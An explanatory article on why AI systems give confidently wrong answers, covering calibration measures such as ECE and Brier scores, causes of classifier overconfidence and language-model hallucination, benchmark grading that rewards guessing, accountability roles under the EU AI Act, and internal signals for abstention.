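# When AI systems are confidently wrong: explaining the error, tracing it and deciding who answers for it

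## What does it mean for an AI system to be confidently wrong?

An AI system is confidently wrong, or makes a confident error, when it gives a false answer and presents it as very likely right. It can express this confidence as a number, such as a score of 98 percent beside a diagnosis, or through wording, such as a flat statement with no "probably" in it. Researchers in statistics and machine learning study how well a system's confidence matches its record of right answers. Lawyers, regulators and scholars of public administration work out who must explain a failure and who must pay for it.

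Classifiers were making confident errors before chatbots existed. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories (a scan into "tumour" or "no tumour", a payment into "fraud" or "legitimate"), and most classifiers attach a score to the category they pick. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text piece by piece. Its characteristic error, called hallucination, is a plausible but false statement. Confident errors and hallucinations overlap, but either can occur without the other. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit with a score of 99 percent makes a confident error but does not hallucinate, while a language model that misdates a treaty but adds "I am not sure of the year" hallucinates without making a confident error. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language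 models, points out that a model may hedge on a claim that the evidence supports and assert one that it does not. How confident a claim sounds is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it is supported.

Confidence matters because people and software act on it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a wrong answer with low confidence may still be useful, because an organisation can send the question to a human reviewer or a stronger model, or set the system to abstain (decline to answer). A confident error triggers none of these precautions.

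### Three things called confidence

Suppose a tax adviser asks a language-model assistant when a client must file a return. The assistant replies, "The deadline is 31 January," but the correct date is 31 October. People use the word "confidence" for three properties of such a reply, and a reply can be confident in one sense but not in another.

One is the probability that the model computes. A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

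$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *T* its length in tokens, and each factor the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root, which brings the figure back to 0.95. They must also decide which tokens count as the answer. In the adviser's case, the relevant doubt is about "January", and the tokens of "The deadline is" carry almost no information about it. The probability of a piece of text also differs from the probability that the text is true. For example, a model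 can split its probability between "31 January" and "January 31st", though both give the same date. Classifiers are simpler because they compute one probability for each category on a fixed list.

Stated confidence is the certainty that a language model expresses in words or as a percentage when asked. ffrench-Constant and colleagues obtain it by asking the model to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the letter is right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this method, where the model gives the number together with the answer, from one where the model rates an existing answer. Stated confidence is practical because anyone can ask for it, even from commercial systems that hide their token probabilities. But the model generates the number token by token, just as it generates the answer, and nothing forces the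 number to equal the computed probability.

A system's wording can also convey confidence. Linguists sort the relevant phrases into weakeners, which express uncertainty ("I think", "possibly"), and strengtheners, which express certainty ("definitely"), and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) applies these categories to language models. A plain statement with neither also sounds sure. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the strength of the wording linguistic assertiveness and treats how well it matches a model's reliability as something to measure separately. *The Polite Liar* (2025) shows how far wording and probability can diverge, using the case of a model whose probabilities match its accuracy exactly but which phrases every answer as settled fact. Readers who trust its wording are wrong 30 percent of the time.

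For the tax reply, the model might compute a probability of 0.62 for "January", state "95 percent" when asked, and write in a completely assured tone. The adviser sees the tone, but she sees the 95 percent only if she asks and never sees the 0.62. Anyone who calls a system "overconfident" therefore needs to say which signal they mean. The term "confidence score" covers any number attached to an output that people read as the chance that the output is correct, whether the model computed it or stated it.

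### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given at 90 percent, 90 percent are right. *CALIBER* (2026) writes the condition as

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every level *p*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this is a property of a population of answers. A model that attaches 70 percent to everything and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can read off in advance which answers are the good ones.

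Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of these bets you win, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 means the right answer always ranks higher. Halving every score would make a well-calibrated system poorly calibrated but wouldn't change its AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order.

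The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

*N* is the number of answers, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A wrong answer given with 98 percent confidence adds 0.96 to the sum, a wrong answer at 60 percent adds 0.36, and a right answer at 98 percent adds almost nothing. Someone who guesses among four options will score 0.1875 on average if they report 25 percent confidence each time, and 0.75 if they report 100 percent.

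Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected result. The algebra is short. If the true chance of being right is *q* and the system reports *p*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The leftover term, *q*(1 − *q*), remains even for a perfectly honest score, so a Brier score mixes calibration with other things. *EpiCaR* (2026) names the components: calibration, resolution (how far answers with different scores really differ in their success rates) and uncertainty (which depends only on the overall share of right answers).

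Expected calibration error, or ECE, isolates the calibration part. The evaluator sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence, say 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

|*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc the share of them that are right, and conf their average confidence. The measure has known weaknesses. The result shifts with the number of bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge about their own choice of ten. The absolute value also hides the direction of the error, which is why they report a signed gap as well, the average of *p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*, where a positive figure means overconfidence. And a system can push its ECE towards zero by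 attaching its average accuracy to every answer, a trick that makes the score useless for sorting.

### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system answers 10,000 questions, 8,000 with 98 percent confidence and 2,000 with 60 percent. It gets 2 percent of the first group wrong, or 160 answers, and 40 percent of the second, or 800. The organisation that runs the system has its staff review every answer below 90 percent confidence. Even if they catch every error they read, they correct only the 800 and never see the 160 high-confidence errors.

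Those 160 answers are the confident errors. Another 7,840 answers have the same score and are right, so nobody can tell the two groups apart by score. Raising the threshold to 99 percent would catch the errors, but it would also send all 10,000 answers to review, so the score would save no work.

Now suppose the "98 percent" answers are right only 90 percent of the time. They contain 800 errors instead of 160, and the reviewers see none of them. The reviewers still get the same 2,000 doubtful answers and find the same 800 mistakes in those, so nothing looks different to them. Only someone who checks a sample of the high-scoring answers against the truth would notice.

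A third system has the same overall accuracy as the calibrated one, 90.4 percent, and assigns 90.4 percent confidence to every answer. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it sends no answers to review.

| System | Errors | Caught | Unseen | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, scores of 98 and 60 percent | 960 | 800 | 160 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.85 |
| Overconfident, "98 percent" right 90 percent of the time | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.68 |
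| One score of 90.4 percent for everything | 960 | 0 | 960 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.50 |

Calibration limits confident errors but does not eliminate them. It holds the error rate among "98 percent" answers to 2 percent, so a service that gives a million such answers a day still gives 20,000 wrong ones. The single-score system also shows why an ECE of zero is weak reassurance without discrimination between right and wrong answers. Language models in use differ widely in calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that some of the training that turns a model into an assistant makes its calibration worse.

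The 2,000 doubtful answers may also be doubtful for different reasons, which a score of 60 percent does not distinguish. Some questions are ambiguous, such as one about "the deadline" that doesn't specify which return the client has to file. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training would not remove it. In other cases the model lacks a fact that more data or a document search could supply, which is epistemic uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention for the ambiguous questions and better information for the gaps in knowledge.

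### Four questions after an error

Suppose the client relies on the adviser's date, files in January and pays a penalty. People will ask several questions, and the answers will come from different sources.

Why the assistant produced "January" is a question of explainability, the degree to which people can be shown why a system produced a given output. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intergovernmental standard revised in 2024, calls for plain information on the data, factors and logic behind an output, so that those affected can understand it and challenge it if it harms them. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in the system, from explainability, which concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it did and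 what the decision means to the user. In everyday usage, "explainability" covers both the how and the why. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and a convincing explanation can lack it.

Traceability means being able to establish which model version, which source document, which instruction and whose decision led to a reply, and it depends on records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) finds a similar distinction in the work of the EU's expert group on AI, which treated traceability as record-keeping and explainability as an account of the technical and human processes behind a decision. One can exist without the other; for example,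 a log may prove that the assistant retrieved last year's guidance page without showing why the model took the wrong date from it.

Accountability concerns who must answer for the mistake, and to whom. Its classic definition comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a professional association. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on possible consequences because they distinguish being held to account from merely providing information. Publishing an error rate on a website does not meet this definition because no particular forum has to examine it. For Bovens, the actor is a person or an organisation, so the tax assistant itself cannot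 fill that role.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate the client or stop the harm. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes it from accountability, which can rest on ethical expectations or a code of conduct and also implies acting to improve the next outcome. The adviser might have to justify herself to her professional body but owe the client nothing. A firm might pay the penalty to close the matter without anyone finding out what went wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that writers on AI treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability, and the tax case shows how much confusion this causes.

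### The parties

The European Union's AI Act has terms for most of the people and firms involved. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional capacity. A downstream provider builds a system around a model, either its own or another company's.

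In the tax case, the company that trained the language model is the provider of the model, and the software firm that turned it into a tax assistant is a downstream provider. The adviser's practice is the deployer. The adviser is a professional user, someone who uses the system in her job and passes its output on. The Act does not list that role separately, and if she were self-employed, she would be the deployer. The client is an affected person. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, applies to affected persons in the EU but does not define the term.

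One organisation can hold two roles. A bank that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name for its own staff is both provider and deployer. Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the roles slightly differently, calling the firms that build on a model "integrators" and adding a group of "overseers".

These parties saw and controlled very different things. The model's provider can inspect the probability the model computed for "January". The software firm chose whether the screen would show any score, and the practice decided which answers its staff must check. The adviser saw the assistant's confidently worded sentence. The client saw the date in a letter from the adviser, with no sign that a machine had supplied it.

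## Why do AI models give wrong answers with high confidence?

A classifier's confident errors come from the formula that turns raw scores into percentages and from training that drives those scores apart. A language model first learns to predict text, which leaves gaps in its knowledge. It fills those gaps with plausible guesses, and later training and testing can reward the guesses.

### How a classifier reaches 99 percent

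A neural-network classifier computes a raw score for each category. A function named softmax then turns the *K* scores *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>K</sub>* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores. With two categories, if the top score is ahead by *g*, the confidence in that category is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>). A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent. More categories lower the figure a little, so a category that scores 5 more than each of nine others gets 94 percent. The percentages always add up to 100, so a network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" will divide 100 percent between those two labels even when the image is a photograph of a bicycle.

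In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network produces a large gap between its scores when an input is very unlike its training data. The network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

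When an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region and stays there, and from then on the gap between two scores changes linearly with α. If the gap is 0.5α + 0.2, for example, it is 0.7 at α = 1, which gives a confidence of 67 percent, and 5.2 at α = 10, which gives 99.5 percent. The confidence keeps climbing towards 100 percent as α grows, even though the network had no training data in that range and is only extrapolating linearly.

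The theorem holds for almost every starting input if no two categories have the same slopes in the outer region. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues note, though, that the same technique can in principle produce high-confidence predictions for images too. Dividing all scores by a constant doesn't help, because confidence still approaches 100 percent as the input grows, only more slowly.

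Softmax alone does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to known training examples, gives each of *K* categories a confidence of about 1/*K* when the input is far from all of those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar guarantee by adding a category that dominates the original ones far from the training data.

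Classifiers can also be overconfident on ordinary inputs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network classified more photographs correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

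Guo and colleagues start their explanation with the penalty that training minimises. For each training example, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, although the answer was already right. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the penalty further by widening the gaps between the scores it gives to different labels. This makes it more confident on new images too, including the ones it gets wrong. In one training run, the share of errors on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the average penalty on those images rose, which means the network's probability estimates were getting worse. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal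 weights small. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that these choices cause the problem.

Unfamiliar data makes this problem worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as the test data became less like the training data. A hospital that installs a new kind of scanner may therefore get more wrong diagnoses and less reliable confidence percentages.

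### Pretraining and the facts that appear once

Language models use softmax too, to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. But they also make false statements because of limits on what they can learn from text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

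This needs proof because some models never make errors. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites true sentences from its training text. Both predict text poorly, so the claim to prove is that *good* predictors make errors.

Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing generation with an easier task, answering the yes-or-no question "Is this a valid output?" Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can sort this pile if we accept each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Write err for the share of false statements in the model's own output and err<sub>iiv</sub> for the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands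 for "is it valid"). Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ is a correction for miscalibration.

The sorter can fail in two ways, and each implies false output:

- It accepts a false statement. The model must then give this statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates the statement more often than random picking would.
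- It rejects a true statement because the model gives it too low a probability. Up to the correction δ, the model's output contains as large a share of such low-probability statements as the training source does. True statements can't fill much of that share, since there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. False statements make up the rest.

Each kind of failure concerns one half of the pile, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

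The correction δ measures how much the model's total probability above the threshold differs from the true total. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling that part would reduce its prediction penalty, which training adjusts the model to lower. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration, but it covers only one threshold and is a weaker test than expected calibration error.

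Birthdays illustrate the inequality. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. A model that has never seen a particular birthday cannot tell the true date from the others. Its sorting error on such birthdays is close to 50 percent, so the bound on its false output is close to 100 percent.

How often will a base model face a fact that it has never seen? Alan Turing found an estimate for questions of this kind: the chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements concern people whose birthday appears only there. Turing's estimate implies that about 20 percent of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people the model has never encountered. Kalai and colleagues call the share of such one-off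 facts the singleton rate, sr, and prove that with a probability of at least 99 percent

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent and a δ of zero, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the base model gets at least 18 percent of the answers wrong. As *N* grows, only the second of these terms shrinks toward zero, so the lower bound approaches about 19.5 percent. With a million examples the bound is about 8 percent, and with 10,000 it is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that errs at most 20.1 percent of the time at 100 million examples, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

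The bound depends on four assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps to predict them. The questions must come in the same proportions as in the training text. The training text must contain no errors, and each fact must be worded in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either of these last two assumptions fails. But the real error rate can be lower than the singleton rate if other facts give clues to the answer, or if users ask mainly about well-documented subjects such as famous people.

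The theorem is about false statements, not how confident they sound. A base model that guesses a birthday may give the date it writes a probability of only 1 in 365. Yet it will probably state the date without hedging, as in "She was born on 7 March", because that is how people write about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues remark that a model would sound unnatural if it announced 1/365 certainty.

Other errors don't involve rare facts. A tax deadline appears on thousands of pages, so the singleton bound would not explain the assistant's "31 January". False statements in the training text might explain it, since base models can repeat them. A model can also be badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1. Language models receive words as tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and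 K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false statements, and compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* points on average, so guessing beats answering "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that picks random dates will score about 2.7 points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that always answers "I don't know" will score zero.

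Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to rate each reply, and may still score "I don't know" lower than an adequate reply that contains a hallucination.

They propose to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. The average score of an answer is then

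$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds the target. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The preprint gives 2, but that would lower the threshold to two thirds.) An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by abstaining.

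| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60 percent | At 80 percent | At 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several national school and university exams have used. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many others still reward guessing. They also want each question to state the confidence target. If the target is hidden, a model that often abstains can score higher or lower than one that often guesses, depending on a penalty that neither could take into account. With a stated target, one model can do well at every target by answering when its chance of being right is above it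 and abstaining otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent of the questions and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

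With a confidence target of 0.5, the newer model would score −4 points per 100 questions and the older one −51. A program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both. The newer model avoided many errors by abstaining, but when it did answer, it was right only 46 percent of the time. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison illustrates the grading problem but does not measure how much grading contributes to confident errors.

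The argument about guessing is mathematically sound. The claim that benchmarks are a main reason hallucinations persist is harder to establish, because it depends on what developers do. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They matter to the extent that developers use benchmark scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release. That is plausible in a competitive industry, but neither the preprint nor the post measures how often it happens.

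### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can also affect confidence directly. The best-known evidence is a pair of GPT-4 charts that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare confidence with accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The base model was well calibrated, but it was clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

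A small calculation shows how a reward can do this. Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where option A is right 60 percent of the time and option B 40 percent. Pretraining charges −log *p* for the correct option, and the average charge is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Its probability then matches the frequency. Now suppose the model earns one point for a correct choice and nothing otherwise. If it picks A with probability *q*, it earns on average

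$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

and this is highest at *q* = 1. The reward pushes the probability of A towards 100 percent, though A is still right only 60 percent of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, so real training stops short of this extreme.

If wrong answers carried a penalty of 3 and the model could abstain, choosing A would earn −0.6 on average, so training would favour abstention. But the model could learn when to abstain without its probabilities for A and B matching how often each is right.

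The evidence on post-training since GPT-4 is mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame parts of post-training for poorer calibration, while Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that reduce hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues also report a 2024 finding by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues that hallucinations first fell and later rose when developers fine-tuned a model on facts that were new to it. The SimpleQA figures are compatible with both views. Two models from one company, less than a year apart, abstained at rates of 1 and 52 percent, so developers can evidently do a lot to influence whether a model guesses. But a higher abstention rate doesn't show that the model's confidence in its remaining answers is better calibrated.

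### Inside the model, the push to answer comes first

A language model might guess because nothing in its internal state marks the question as unanswerable, or it might contain such a signal and answer anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the second case. They took up the grading argument, citing its peer-reviewed version (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, April 2026), and asked what happens inside a model when it could abstain.

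The study tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These are small compared with leading commercial systems. It used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, including questions with no definitive answer, reading exercises whose passage lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

Before the model writes its first token, Nguyen and colleagues measure whether it leans towards answering or abstaining. They take the highest raw score among tokens that do not open an abstention and subtract the highest among tokens that do, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering, and a negative margin means it leans towards abstaining. The margin correctly predicted whether the full reply would answer or abstain in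 97.6 percent of cases.

The margin did distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the language model that produce this lean. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a sublayer that processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so one can calculate how much each contributes to the margin. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, first with pressure to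 open all the gates and then with pressure to close them. Most gates opened in the first run and closed in the second. Gates that stayed open in the second run mark components that promote answering, and gates that stayed closed in the first mark components that promote abstaining.

The gates that resisted identified a median of 5.2 percent of components, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones. On unanswerable questions, the lean towards answering grows in every case until about 80 percent of the way through the model. It then falls sharply if the model ends up abstaining, but keeps rising for a while if it ends up answering.

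The researchers then amplified the components directly. Moderately amplifying those that promote abstaining cut wrongly attempted answers by about a third, but raised the share of answerable questions the models declined from 32 to 41.5 percent. Even much stronger amplification did not eliminate the wrong attempts. By contrast, a tenfold amplification of the components that promote answering nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

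When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that "promote answering", the models abstained *less*, and the margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. They conclude that these components also help to distinguish the two kinds of question, besides pushing the models towards an answer. A push towards answering and a weak push towards abstaining therefore don't fully explain the models' behaviour.

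As a further check, they trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity to decide when to abstain. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the models' own tendency to answer or abstain. The same kind of classifier, trained on an equally large set of random components outside the circuit, was also right only 69 percent of the time. However, HaMI, an earlier method that uses a model's full internal activity, averaged 79 percent, so useful signals are not confined to the circuit.

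The experiments cover only questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to answer them. The tax deadline question has an answer, but the model gets it wrong, sometimes even when other tests suggest that it has the right answer stored. Researchers have also used diagrams called attribution graphs to trace some hallucinations to misfires in the parts of a model that recognise familiar names.

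### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, however good the training. They offer several proofs, one of which uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. They list all models and all possible questions in order, then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from what model 1 says, the answer to question 2 differs from what model 2 says, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question.

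The argument shows that no list of models can match every conceivable set of truths, but not that a given model must be wrong about medicine or tax law, since the proof uses a set of truths built specifically to contradict the models. Its definition of hallucination also includes "I don't know", because abstaining differs from the answer defined as correct.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof doesn't establish this. It assigns question *k* to the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder after dividing *k* by *k* + 1, which is always *k*. Each model therefore gets only one question, as before. Assigning the questions to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that every model recurs infinitely often, would repair the proof, but the objection about abstention would remain.

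Another proof by Mohsin and colleagues uses the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. If a model got only finitely many cases wrong, adding a table of the correct answers to those cases would produce an algorithm that solves the problem, which Turing showed is impossible. So the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. The logic is sound, but the theorem allows the model only two replies, "halts" or "does not halt". Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse to answer, which they describe as revealing incompleteness.

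Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their inequality implies that such a system must have a large δ, so it would be a poor model of ordinary text, but an assistant doesn't need to reproduce the distribution of text on the internet.

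The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about whether an abstention counts as a failure. A system can avoid every false statement by answering fewer questions, but if abstentions count as failures, some failures are unavoidable because some questions have no answer that a computer could find. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work on this trade-off, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

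The database and calculator show that a system can be free of hallucinations, but such a system would be of little use to the tax adviser, who wants answers to questions nobody listed in advance. To abstain at the right moments, a general assistant needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions and still gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the total.

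## Why does the confidence score fail to flag the error, and can it be repaired?

To decide when an assistant should abstain, a developer can estimate its chance of being right from its token probabilities, the confidence it states, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or the network's internal activations. These estimates are lower for many wrong answers. But none involves checking the answer against the outside world, so an error that the model produces readily and consistently can still get a high score.

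### What each signal measures

Token probability measures how strongly the model prefers one continuation to the alternatives. If thousands of web pages put "31 January" after "the deadline is", a model may give "January" a high probability even for a client whose deadline is in October. Token probability can be even less informative when a model reasons at length before it answers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, and the probability of the answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.68 to 0.75. A likely reason is that the model has already written out a solution before it answers, so the answer can be highly probable just because it matches the working, even if the working is wrong.

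When developers ask models to state their confidence, the models tend to pick from a few high numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5 percent of the answers, and their scores clustered at high values for wrong answers as well as right ones.

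To measure agreement, the developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the answers. A plain count would treat "31 January" and "January 31st" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 and a 2024 paper in *Nature* made widely known, avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the probability that falls in group *i*, then

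$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If all ten answers mean 31 January, the entropy is 0. If six mean 31 January and four give the same date in October, it is 0.67, and if the answers split evenly among five dates, it is 1.61. A high value is a sign that the model has no settled answer.

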